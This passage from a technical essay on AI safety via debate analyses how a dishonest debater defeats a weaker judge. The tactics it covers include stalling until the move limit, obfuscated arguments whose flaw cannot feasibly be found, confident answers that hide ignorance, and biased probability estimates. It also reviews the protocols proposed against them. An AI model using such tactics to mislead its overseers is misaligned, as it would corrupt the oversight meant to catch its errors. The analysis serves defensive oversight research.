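This kind of error is most likely near the limit. With 20 interruptions, Bob has to make 50 moves as White and can't waste any of them. If he has a 1 per cent chance of wasting each move, he finishes in time only about 60 per cent of the time. With ten interruptions he needs only 40 moves of his own and can waste ten, so he almost never runs out of time. This assumes that a wasted move only uses up time and leaves him in a winning position. A judge could therefore give more weight to an unfinished game if Bob never came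 close to winning, but in many games a judge weaker than the debaters cannot tell how close he came.

Finding the quickest win, like finding the true midpoints in halving, may also take far more computation than any real debater has. The same problem arises outside games. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that the opponent can find only by guessing.

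For the same reason, a debater can lose for honestly reporting ignorance. Suppose White has a win in 30 moves that is very hard to see. Alice doesn't know who wins, so she answers "undecided at depth 100". That is a claim about the game rather than about her knowledge, so it is false, and she loses if Bob finds the win. Irving and colleagues want debaters to admit ignorance both when they don't know the answer and when the debate would take too long, but playing the game out tests only whether the debate would take too long.

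An unfinished game also doesn't rule out a shorter way to debate the question. In the game with a trillion matches, 100 moves of play remove at most 300 of them, so the starting position is undecided at depth 100, but a two-move debate about Alice's labelling program settles who wins. Similarly, debaters who counted the primes up to a trillion one number at a time would be nowhere near finished after 100 moves, but with halving they need only 40 exchanges. In such cases, Alice can truthfully say that 100 moves of play don't settle the game without having shown that 100 moves of debate can't settle the question.

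### How often debaters should admit ignorance

A debate in ordinary language has no board to show that it is unfinished, so the judge has to decide whether a plea of ignorance is justified. In the holiday example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To rebut this, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, including any that the judge finds hard to compare with it. If the judge accepts too easily that two things cannot be compared, ignorance becomes the best answer to almost every question and debate becomes useless, but if the judge hardly ever accepts it, the debaters have a reason to sound certain.

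Irving and colleagues call this a balance issue and note that people can measure only part of it. If debaters plead ignorance too often, the people running the debates will notice because they get few answers. But they may not notice when Alice gives a confident answer instead of admitting ignorance as she should, if Bob cannot win by pointing this out.

The interruption example shows how that can happen. Suppose Black has 21 interruptions and Alice claims that White can win within 100 moves. She is right that White can win, but it takes 102 moves. Bob plays Black, overlooks one interruption and loses on move 100. The judge sees a legal game that White won in time, just as if there had been only 20 interruptions. In the second tree, a similar mistake would also lead the judge to the wrong value. If Min accepted that 2 moves were enough and Max carelessly went left, the judge would conclude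 that the value was at most 4, when it is 5.

A single unjustified plea of ignorance is hard to detect too, because it succeeds only when Bob has missed the refutation. One could estimate both kinds of error with positions whose answers are known, such as the chess problems Zermelo mentioned, in which someone has proved that a player can force checkmate in a given number of moves. A tester could set the limit just above or just below that number and count how often the debaters give the wrong answer. The results would be less informative about harder positions, where quick wins are easier to miss and nobody knows the right answer.

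Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance acceptable when a question is beyond the judge, but warn that successful lies could be disastrous. On that view, a system that sometimes claims ignorance without good reason is safer than one that sometimes hides its ignorance, provided it still answers enough questions to be useful.

Debaters can learn to admit ignorance only if the rules let them. The original rules do, because each debater chooses its own answer, but experiments often assign the answers to measure how often the correct side wins. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives the debaters two opposing statements to defend for three rounds and forbids them to concede or abandon their side. A debater that thinks three rounds can't settle the question isn't allowed to say so and stop defending its statement. Such an experiment can test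 whether the judge finds the truth when one of the statements is true, but it can't show whether debaters would admit ignorance at the right times.

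## Scoring an unfinished debate when the losing side plays for time

A debate that runs out of moves still needs a verdict, because the verdict sets the training reward. The debaters know how the judge will score an unfinished debate, and they play accordingly. A debater who can't win may be able to avoid losing by keeping the debate going until the moves run out.

### Four rules for the limit

In the earlier game, White's plan wins in 60 moves and each interruption by Black adds two. With 21 interruptions White needs 102 moves, so a game limited to 100 ends unfinished although White is winning. The table shows four ways to score it and what follows from each verdict under optimal play.

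| Rule for an unfinished game | What the losing side does | What the verdict establishes |
|---|---|---|
| It counts against the debater who claimed a quick win | Holds out until the limit | Whether the claimed win within *d* moves exists |
| It is a draw | Holds out until the limit | A win is genuine, and a draw means the position is undecided at depth *d* |
| Black wins it | Black holds out, but White gains nothing by delay | A win for White is genuine, and a win for Black means only that White has no forced win within *d* moves |
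| The judge estimates who is ahead | Heads for a position that looks better than it is | Nothing certain, unless the judge's estimates are right wherever the debaters can steer the game |

If the dispute is about time, as in the debates about whether *d* moves are enough, it is safe to score an unfinished game against the debater who claimed a quick win.

Scoring an unfinished debate as a draw rewards delay, because a losing debater gets half a win instead of a loss. Discarding unfinished debates instead would bias the remaining results. Suppose the honest debater would win 90 debates out of 100 with enough time, and the dishonest one keeps 60 of those 90 from finishing. The honest debater then wins 30 of the 40 finished debates, so the judge's accuracy falls from 90 to 75 per cent.

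Making both sides lose an unfinished debate would stop rewarding delay, but it could also discourage honest objections. Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes an example from Vojtěch Kovařík in which a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 per cent, but also carry a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. The debater should speak up if a confused judge declares a draw, but does better to say nothing if a confused judge makes both sides lose.

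If unfinished debates always go to the same side, the other side bears the burden of proof. For the question "Is this program safe to release?", the natural default is "no". A safe program then fails if its defence takes too long, but in the idealised model an unsafe program never passes under optimal play. A second debate with the opposite default shows whether "no" was proved or was only the default.

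A judge who estimates the outcome can give White credit for a win that is two moves away. But the debaters choose which positions the judge estimates, and the losing side can exploit this. Suppose the judge misjudges 1 per cent of final positions, and the losing side can choose between 100 final positions with its last move. If the errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that the judge would misjudge at least one of those 100.

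### The horizon effect in computer chess

Early chess programs had the same difficulty. They searched a fixed number of moves ahead and then scored the resulting positions with a rough formula based largely on the value of the pieces. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, coined the term "horizon effect" for the errors that arise when such a formula interacts with the rules for ending the search.

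In an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis, Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. The program looks three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and then considers only captures.

1. It first tries retreating the bishop. Black advances a pawn and traps it, and the program sees that it will lose the bishop.
2. It then tries pushing a pawn to attack a black knight. Black takes the pawn, and White retreats the bishop with the third move.
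3. The search is now over. Black's trapping move is not a capture, so the program doesn't consider it and scores the bishop as safe.

The program therefore gives up the pawn. The bishop is still in danger on the program's next turn, so the program gives up a rook for a bishop to gain more time. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, shows a position that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s would instead give away four pawns to delay losing the rook, and then draw.

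In chess, the delay eventually worsens the program's position because the game continues, but a debate stops at its length limit, before the delay can hurt the losing debater. If a debate lasted three moves and the judge scored it with this program's formula, pushing the pawn would be good play for White.

Berliner also described the opposite error, in which a program plays for an advantage that won't last. In his example, a program exchanges pieces so that its knight reaches a strong central square on the last move of the search. Black can drive the knight away on the next move, but the search ends before then. A debater can do something similar by saving a bold claim for the last statement, when the opponent can no longer reply.

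Some programmers tried to correct the effect by searching two moves further along the line the program rated best. This exposes a threat the program has delayed by one exchange, but not one that takes longer to carry out. Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" was not enough. He suggested, among other things, keeping a description of every threat found during the search and checking each one before scoring the final position. A judge could similarly list the objections a debater was facing when the subject changed, and return to them before giving a verdict.

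### Wins that the fifty-move rule turns into draws

The fifty-move rule in chess shows what a draw at the limit does in practice. Endgame tables, which contain the result of perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces, show which wins the rule takes away. With two bishops against a knight, for example, the stronger side may need 66 moves just to capture the knight, so the defender can claim a draw first, even in a lost position. Of the 135 endings with six pieces, counting the kings, and no pawns, the rule affects 63.

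Haworth's *Chess Endgame News* describes tables by Ronald de Man that list five possible results instead of three. They distinguish a true draw from a win or loss that the fifty-move rule turns into a draw. A debate judge would need the same distinction to interpret a draw correctly, but has no such table.

The limit also changes how the winning side should play. In a separate article, Haworth notes that a player near the limit can follow the usual measures of best play and still fail to win in time. The quickest route to checkmate may go more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, while a slower route restarts the count with a pawn move. An honest debater with a limited number of moves may similarly have to choose an argument that finishes in time over the one that explains the subject best.

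The chess limit counts only moves without progress. A debate could copy it by counting the moves since the judge last settled a point, but it would also need to bar debaters from reopening settled points. Otherwise, a debater could keep restarting the count.

The international federation for correspondence chess accepts results from endgame tables, which in effect suspends the fifty-move rule for positions with six pieces or fewer. An estimate at the limit is completely reliable for these positions, because the tables contain the solution to every position that could come up.

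### Debates that reveal one fact at a time

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey study unfinished debates using a model they call a feature debate, rather than a board game. The model describes the world as an endless list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. The debaters argue over the value of some function of these features, which is also between 0 and 1.

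1. Both debaters see every feature, and each states an answer.
2. In each round, each debater reveals one feature that nobody has revealed yet. A debate of *N* rounds therefore has 2*N* moves.
3. The judge knows how likely each possible world was at the start. From the revealed features, the judge works out the average value of the function in the worlds that remain possible.
4. Each debater loses points equal to the distance between this average and their own answer, and gains points equal to the opponent's distance.

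If Alice answers 0.9, Bob answers 0.2 and the judge ends at 0.7, Alice scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and Bob scores −0.3. The model leaves out lies about the features because the opponent could point out a lie, and the judge could then check that feature and punish the liar. But the judge does not account for the debaters choosing which features to reveal.

If the function depends on at most *N* features, *N* rounds are enough. Either debater alone can reveal all of them, so the judge reaches the right value whatever the other debater does.

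With *N* + 1 features this can fail. Suppose there are three rounds, and the question is whether an odd number of the first four features are 1. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the four are 1, 0, 1, 1, so the answer is yes. Alice reveals the first three, which include two ones, and Bob reveals features 5, 6 and 7, which are irrelevant. The answer now depends on whether the fourth feature is 1, which is as likely as not, so the judge's probability for yes is 1/2, as it was at the start and after every move.

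With "yes" written as 1 and "no" as 0, the best answer in this debate is 1/2. If Alice gives the true answer, 1, and Bob answers 1/2, she scores −1/2 and he scores 1/2. The same happens for any *N*, and since the truth is always 0 or 1, the expected error is 1/2. Six moves would have been enough to reveal all four features only if Bob had helped. With a fourth round, Alice could reveal the last feature herself.

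The judge's error can be as large as 1 when the question is whether *N* + 1 features all equal 1 and the true answer is yes. Alice has to reveal every feature, and Bob only has to avoid helping her. The size of the error depends on how unlikely each feature was to be 1. If 0 and 1 are equally likely and Alice has revealed three of four features, the judge gives a probability of 1/2 that all four are 1. If each feature had only a 1 per cent chance of being 1, the judge's probability is 0.01, an error of 0.99. In the proof by Kovařík and Carey, a feature can take any value from 0 to 1, so the chance that it is exactly 1 is zero. The judge's probability therefore stays at 0, an error of 1, until Alice has revealed all the features.

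Kovařík and Carey also model stalling by adding pairs of features to a question. Each pair is an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. The pairs don't affect the judge's figure at first, but when Bob reveals a problem, the figure drops to 0 until Alice reveals the fix. Some problems take several features to fix, so Alice may need several statements to answer one of Bob's.

Suppose Alice needs four statements to make her case, and Bob can raise five problems with it. If each fix takes one statement, nine rounds are enough for her, and if each takes three, she needs 19. She can reveal a fix before Bob raises the problem, so he gains nothing by saving his problems for the last move. But if Bob never runs out of problems, a longer debate doesn't help Alice, because every new round gives him time to raise another.

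The limit does much less harm when later facts matter less. In one version of the model, each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature. If the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, the third by at most 1/8 and so on, the proof implies that 55 rounds bring the judge within 0.006 of the truth. Alice can achieve this by revealing the most important digits, whatever Bob reveals.

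### Evasion in debates between people

Barnes and colleagues saw debaters play for time when they ran debates between people at OpenAI in 2019. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. They wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most 10 minutes on the debate.

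At first the debaters wrote free text in turns. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked for an explanation, and added a question on another point. This used up a turn and moved the discussion away from the weak part of the argument.

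Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules.

1. Each debater supports their position with two to four smaller claims, using at most 250 characters in total.
2. Each then raises objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument.
4. If there are challenged objections, the next round is about only one of them. To be cautious, the rules let the dishonest debater choose which.
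5. When the debate reaches a depth limit, or no challenged objection is left, the judge decides who is right about the claim in the final round. Whoever wins this round wins the whole debate.

In the last step, called arbitration, the judge still has to estimate whether a claim is true, but the claim is much narrower than the original one. For example, a false claim that there are nine primes up to 20 leads to a claim that there are five up to 10, and then to a claim that there are two between 5 and 10. A debater can still avoid a question, but can't keep the whole subject in dispute.

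The depth limit matters if the argument is very large. If each round divides a claim into four, five rounds narrow the debate to one of 1,024 parts. In an argument of a million steps, the judge would still have to assess nearly 1,000 steps.

The rules also give a losing debater reasons to gamble. A debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning should raise any objection with a better chance than that, even a bad one, so the judge can't infer much from the mere fact that someone objected.

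Barnes and colleagues were still concerned that a dishonest debater could force a draw through delay or confusion, and that cross-examination might create new ways to do it. Because people can't be copied for cross-examination, one of their substitutes lets a debater return to an earlier round when the opponent answers a question unexpectedly. The opponent commits to an answer, and they replay the debate from there. This version relies on good faith, because a debater who expected to lose could keep going back and stop the debate from advancing.

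### A debater who can always reply

Demski worries in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that almost any argument, true or false, may have a convincing reply. If each reply wins the judge over until the next one, whoever speaks last wins. A dishonest debater who has been refuted would lose by conceding, but has about an even chance of winning by continuing to argue.

He proposed scoring each statement as the debate goes on. A debater gains 1 point for a reply that seems to defeat the previous argument, and the opponent loses 2. The debate can end at random after any turn. Suppose the chance of it ending is 10 per cent, and the opponent will refute a certain lie if the debate continues. If the penalty were only 1 point, telling the lie would gain 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average. With a penalty of 2, it loses 0.8 points, so the debater does better to concede.

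In the comments, Rohin Shah objected that the penalty can also deter an honest debater from replying. Suppose Alice opens with a lie. Bob gains a point by refuting it, but loses two if Alice then finds another convincing lie. If he thinks she is more likely than not to find one, he should concede, which leaves her first lie unrefuted. Shah also argued that if every argument has a convincing reply, nothing in the game separates honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome.

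His alternative was to assume that some honest arguments have no convincing reply. If the dishonest side runs out of replies before the debate ends, the honest side gets the last word and wins under ordinary zero-sum scoring. Demski accepted much of this and conceded that he had little argument left for his unequal scores. He preferred a weaker assumption, that convincing lies always exist but are harder to find in training than honest refutations. Neither assumption has been proved for human judges. The second is about what training will find, so an analysis of optimal play can't settle it.

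Fixed-length debates also pose a problem for Shah's argument, because the honest argument has to reach something the judge can check before the limit. He thought it unlikely that every question has such an argument. A commenter who had worked on OpenAI's debate rules replied that an answer whose argument ends within the limit will beat answers whose arguments do not. The problem then remains only for questions where no true answer has a short enough argument.

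A dishonest debater can also build an endless argument instead of attacking the honest one. In Demski's example, Bob claims that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 3 is one more than 2. If Alice challenges this, he can say that 2 + 3 is 6 because 2 + 4 is 7, and so on. Anyone can see that these sums are wrong, but on an unfamiliar subject the judge might not notice an error until the argument reached a fact they could check, and an argument of this kind never reaches one.

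Shah suggested exploring both debaters' arguments in parallel, which takes about twice as much work. Bob then can't keep the judge from seeing Alice's argument by extending his own. If Alice's argument has ended in checkable facts by the time the debate reaches its limit and Bob's hasn't, the judge has a reason to rule against Bob. This resembles the rule that an unfinished game counts against the side that claimed a quick win.

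Limiting the number of replies doesn't help if the replies keep getting longer. Another commenter imagined a debater who speaks for 10 minutes, an opponent who needs 20 to answer, and a response that takes 40. At that rate the tenth speech would last more than 85 hours. Limiting the length of each speech prevents this, but may also cut off an honest explanation.

### Asking the judge after every move

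One practical check is to ask the judge after each move how likely each answer is, without telling the debaters, and see whether these estimates are still changing at the end. The table shows the results for feature debates with six moves. Alice opens and defends the true answer, and the figures are the judge's percentages for that answer. In the last two rows, each feature had a 1 per cent chance of being 1, but all of them are 1.

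| Question | Judge's opinion after moves 1 to 6 | Does the judge end up favouring the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Is an odd number of three features equal to 1, if 0 and 1 are equally likely? | 50, 50, 50, 50, 100, 100 | Yes |
| The same question about four features | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | No, the judge has no opinion |
| Is an odd number of seven features equal to 1, if ones are rare? | 94, 5, 96, 3, 98, 1 | No |
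| Are all of four features equal to 1, if ones are rare? | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | No |

The debate about seven features clearly fails the check. Every new 1 switches the count between odd and even, and the judge always expects it to be the last. The judge is therefore nearly certain after every move, and ends up wrong because Bob spoke last. If Bob had opened and Alice had spoken last, she could have left the judge more than 90 per cent sure of the truth.

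A judge's opinion can be steady without being correct. In the debate about four equally likely features, the judge stays at 50 per cent, which at least shows there is no verdict to rely on. In the last row, the judge is steadily confident of the wrong answer, and asking for more opinions won't reveal the error. A late change can also be correct, as in the first row, where Alice reveals the third relevant feature on the fifth move.

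If the judge's opinion changes near the end of a debate, the people running it can allow more moves to see whether the new opinion lasts. But two extra moves won't expose a delaying tactic that lasts longer than that, as Berliner found with chess programs.

Another test is to repeat the debate with the speaking order reversed. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if this changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate is probably far from finding the truth. In 100 debates with a random speaking order, the last speaker should win about half. If the last speaker wins 80, speaking order is deciding many of the debates. The example with four equally likely features would pass this test because the judge stays at 50 per cent in either order.

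Sometimes it is safe to stop early. If each argument is an independent piece of evidence, their effects add up on a log-odds scale. Suppose the judge is 5 units in Alice's favour on this scale, and the verdict changes at zero. Three rounds remain, and Bob's latest argument moved the judge by 1 unit. If the debaters present their strongest evidence first, Bob can move the judge by at most 3 more units, so he can no longer win. This reasoning fails if he can save a strong argument for the end, or if one argument changes the meaning of another, as in the questions about odd and even numbers.

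If the judge's opinion keeps swinging after the extra moves, or depends on who spoke last, the people running the debate should record the question as unsettled at that length. In training, they also have to choose a reward for that result. An even split would again give a losing debater a reason to keep the judge undecided.

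## Checking that an honest debater can find the winning moves

The proof that debates of polynomial length decide PSPACE assumes that a debater who has a winning move always finds it, even though finding it may take exponential time. In a debate between real systems, Bob may be answering a false claim and have a winning reply that neither he nor Alice can find.

This affects the two sides unequally. Alice chooses how to divide up her argument and Bob has to find the flaw in it, so she can look for an argument whose flaw is as hard as possible to find.

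### A false claim that a number has no factors

Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. If it were the product of two smaller numbers, at least one of them would be at most 92, since 93 × 93 is 8,649. She therefore claims that no number from 2 to 92 divides it, and splits this claim into claims about smaller ranges.

| Alice's claim | True or false |
|---|---|
| No number from 2 to 24 divides 8,633 | True |
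| No number from 25 to 47 divides 8,633 | True |
| No number from 48 to 70 divides 8,633 | True |
| No number from 71 to 92 divides 8,633 | False, because 89 × 97 = 8,633 |

Bob can try all 91 divisions, find the factor 89 and dispute the last range. But Alice can make the same argument about a 617-digit product of two huge primes. Nobody knows a feasible way to factor such a number on an ordinary computer, and a lot of encryption depends on this. If Bob picks one of four ranges at random each time, he needs about 512 correct choices in a row to reach the factor, and his chance of making them is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

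Yet Bob can easily tell that Alice is wrong. If *N* is an odd prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by *N* leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 isn't prime, although the test doesn't reveal a factor. A computer can run such tests quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits.

Barnes and Christiano call this kind of argument obfuscated. It is false, but neither debater can feasibly find the flaw. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Cross-examination doesn't help, because her isolated copies can all repeat the same false claim, and Bob would still have to know which claim to ask about.

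Bob could instead offer his own argument, which consists of the test's result and a proof that the test is reliable. Alice can then make the same complaint he made about her argument, that some step must be wrong but she can't tell which. Any step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be correct, but so will almost any step in Alice's argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could persuade the judge that a mistake in a short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a huge number, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They worry about arguments where this difference in difficulty is harder to explain, and they describe how to construct them.

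Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is equally likely to be true or false. She then claims "A" and "A implies F", which together imply F. She defends the first claim in the same way using another uncertain statement B, and the second using C. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false.

| Is A true? | Are B and C true? | The false claim |
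|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | B implies A |
| No | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| Yes | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| Yes | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

Each further round doubles the number of claims, but still only one of them is false. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, so a debater who can't settle any of the chosen statements has about a one in a million chance of picking the false one.

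As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build arguments like this for every physics question in their experiments with people. Honest arguments looked similar. They partly wrote out two honest arguments, and less than half of each already contained about 30 claims. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim at the end of a branch. An expert may distrust an argument after years of solving similar problems, but can't easily turn that experience into steps that a lay judge can check.

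A tester can measure how well Bob copes by multiplying two large primes and giving the debaters only the product. The tester knows which range contains the smaller prime, and can count how often Bob chooses that range.

### Why limited debaters reach only MA

One remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument before Bob replies. A reader suggested this to Barnes and Christiano, with each debater free to quote the other's text. Barnes agreed that it works, but only when the argument is short enough to write down. In that case, a model trained to imitate a human checker could also go over every step without a debate.

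In terms of complexity classes, Barnes and Christiano say that debaters who run in polynomial time reduce debate from PSPACE to MA. MA stands for Merlin–Arthur, after the wizard who supplies proofs and the king who checks them. A problem is in MA if there is a polynomial-time checker that may toss coins and has these two properties:

- If the answer is yes, some proof of polynomial length makes the checker accept with probability above 2/3.
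- If the answer is no, every such proof makes the checker accept with probability below 1/3.

Running the checker 101 times and taking the majority verdict brings the chance of an error below 1 in 1,000. NP is the special case where the checker uses no randomness and makes no errors.

The reduction to MA follows from a short argument. Suppose an honest Alice runs in polynomial time once she has some polynomial-length special knowledge, such as a solution she found during training. Suppose also that an honest Bob runs in polynomial time, and that the honest side always wins with probability above 2/3.

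1. Alice hands over the text instead of debating.
2. The checker uses it to play Alice's side, and plays Bob's side with Bob's honest strategy.
3. The checker runs the judge on the resulting debate and accepts if Alice wins.

Both conditions for MA hold. If the answer is yes, some text makes Alice win with probability above 2/3. If the answer is no, Bob beats every possible Alice with probability above 2/3, so her chance of winning is below 1/3 whatever the text.

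The argument works for any polynomial number of moves, so adding moves doesn't widen the class beyond MA, though it may still save the judge time. Since every problem in MA is also in Σ₂P, unlimited debaters could settle in two moves anything these debaters can settle.

Barnes and Christiano also name two kinds of argument that a judge could still trust. One is small enough for Bob to find a flaw by choosing at random. The other is robust, meaning it stays correct unless it contains many flaws.

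### Random simulations and shared random numbers

Even when Alice can write everything down, she can cheat in another way if the computation has random steps. Suppose the debate is about a simulated drug trial in which each of 1,000 patients recovers with probability 1/2, and Alice's answer is right only if at least 600 recover. This happens in about 1 run in 7 billion, but Alice can write out a run with 600 recoveries. Bob has no false step to point to, just as with the 40 coin tosses that all came up heads.

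*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* prevents this by making the debaters generate the randomness together. In each round they produce one bit of the run.

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
2. Alice asks an isolated copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks an isolated copy of Alice for another.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. The next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
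4. Bob can abort the debate at this point if Alice has broken the rules, for example by stating a wrong probability. The judge then samples that step many times and rules for Bob if the observed frequency is too far from Alice's figure. Otherwise Alice wins.
5. If Bob never aborts, the last bit of the run decides the debate.

For example, suppose Alice states a probability of 0.5 and the two numbers are 0.83 and 0.41. They add up to 1.24. Dropping the whole part leaves 0.24, which is below 0.5, so the bit is 1. If Bob's number is random and Alice's copy chooses its number without seeing his, the result is random whatever her copy chooses, so Alice can no longer pick the 600 patients who recover.

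She can still state slightly wrong probabilities. The true chance that more than half the patients recover is about 49 per cent, but if she states each patient's probability as 0.51 instead of 0.50, the chance comes out at about 73 per cent. A judge would need many samples to notice an error of one percentage point in a single patient's probability.

The protocol therefore applies only to computations whose results don't react too strongly to small changes in the black box's answer probabilities. The black box can represent a person's judgement or a measurement. A computation is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every black-box answer by at most *ε* changes the probability of the final result by at most *Kε*. (The printed definition uses a strict inequality.) The following values of *K* are for computations that use 1,000 judgements.

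| How the result depends on 1,000 judgements | Approximate *K* |
|---|---|
| The program picks one judgement at random and reports it | 1 |
| The majority decides, and each judgement is equally likely to be yes or no | 25 |
| All must be yes, and each is almost certain to be | 1,000 |

The number of judgements the judge needs grows with *K*². The protocol therefore saves effort only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. For an evenly split majority vote, *K* grows in proportion to that square root, so the judge may as well consider every vote.

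### How many samples the judge needs

If Bob aborts, the judge takes 192 × (150*K*)² × ln 100 samples of the disputed step. For *K* = 1 this is

192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The judge rules for Bob if the observed frequency differs from Alice's figure by at least 1/(600*K*), or about 0.17 percentage points for *K* = 1.

This number of samples doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but it is impractical if each sample is a person's verdict. In an example from the paper, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one because of its methods. She says there is a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob disagrees and aborts. For *K* = 1, Alice wins only if between about 74.8 and 75.2 per cent of verdicts find a clear flaw, and checking this would take 20 million verdicts on one study.

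Some of this comes from a loose calculation. The proof uses a version of the Chernoff bound, which limits how often a sample average strays far from the true value. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, gives the same 98 per cent reliability with about 3.3 million samples. The researchers also checked a slightly different version of the protocol in Lean, a program for verifying proofs, and advise readers to trust the constants in the Lean version if in doubt.

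The debaters need far more samples because each has to estimate the probability at every step. For a million steps with *K* = 1, the printed formula gives about 80 million samples per step, or up to 8 × 10¹³ in all. The debaters get these samples from their own predictions of what people would say, not by asking people.

| | How the work grows with the number of steps *T* and with *K* |
|---|---|
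| An honest debater's computing time | *K*² × *T* × log *T* |
| The judge's requests for a verdict | *K*², whatever the value of *T* |
| A dishonest debater's computing time | No limit, but extra time doesn't help |

The correct side has at least a 60 per cent chance of winning one debate, so a majority vote over about 130 debates is 99 per cent reliable.

"Doubly-efficient" means the judge needs little computation and an honest debater needs only polynomial time. If Alice first supplies a solution, the same protocol works for problems in MA whose checker meets the Lipschitz condition. Obfuscated arguments don't defeat the protocol, because Alice has to write out every step and Bob has time to check them all. For the 617-digit number, she would have to write out all the divisions, which she can't do.

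The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human verdicts very precisely. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* acknowledges that this may overstate their power, and leaves open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

### Bob gives probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Writing everything out loses the main benefit of halving, which is that the debaters can settle a long argument while explaining only a small part of it. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way to keep this benefit. Bob estimates how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than having to say where the flaw is, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

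1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim under discussion into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false among these claims.
4. Alice chooses one of them to discuss next, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that claim. At the last level, a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

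Alice earns points if Bob contradicts himself in the direction she predicted. Suppose he gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and she says this is too high. She then splits the claim into parts, and his probabilities for the parts imply only 0.4 for the whole, so she gains 0.5 times the stakes at that level. If she had said his estimate was too low, she would have lost the same amount. The stakes rise at each level, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in a contradiction recovers more than she lost earlier.

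In the factor example, Bob knows that one of Alice's four ranges contains the smaller factor, but not which one. He gives each range a 3/4 chance of containing no factor. Alice says that his estimate for one range is too low. If she chose the range at random, she gains 1/4 with probability 3/4 and loses 3/4 with probability 1/4, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would need to know something about where the factor is.

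The proof shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and whose probabilities she can't, on average, tell from the truth. It constructs Bob by correcting his estimates every time Alice's strategy could detect an error in them. Only a limited number of corrections are possible, which keeps his strategy small. But nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers, so training still has to find a suitable Bob. The bound on Bob's size also grows very quickly with the number of claims in each split. Going from 2 claims to 10 multiplies it by about 84 million.

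### Stable arguments and average guarantees

An honest Alice can win reliably only if her argument is stable. Suppose her argument depends on ten steps, all of which are true. A dishonest Bob claims that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each step a 0.9 probability of being true, which is off by only 0.1, but gives the whole argument a probability of 0. Alice can earn only a little by challenging his estimate for any single step.

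An argument is *ρ*-stable at a given split if the conclusion comes out wrong with probability at most *ρε* whenever each part is judged wrongly with probability at most *ε*. The ten-step argument has *ρ* = 10. If a conclusion rests on the majority of many studies and two thirds support it, *ρ* is about 4, however many studies there are.

The first version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities. Three researchers who joined later found and fixed it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version, which limits the change in each part's overall probability.

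The guarantee is about averages over a set of questions, so the judge may still get an individual question wrong. If there are *d* levels, an honest Alice who can answer every part of a stable argument has an expected score of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹. If she answers only 90 per cent of the questions correctly, a suitable Bob can limit her average score to about 90 per cent of that, so she does better by being right more often.

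The result also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, which is a weaker kind of equilibrium than the earlier protocols use. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best response to it. Alice commits first, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on hers in complicated ways, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice.

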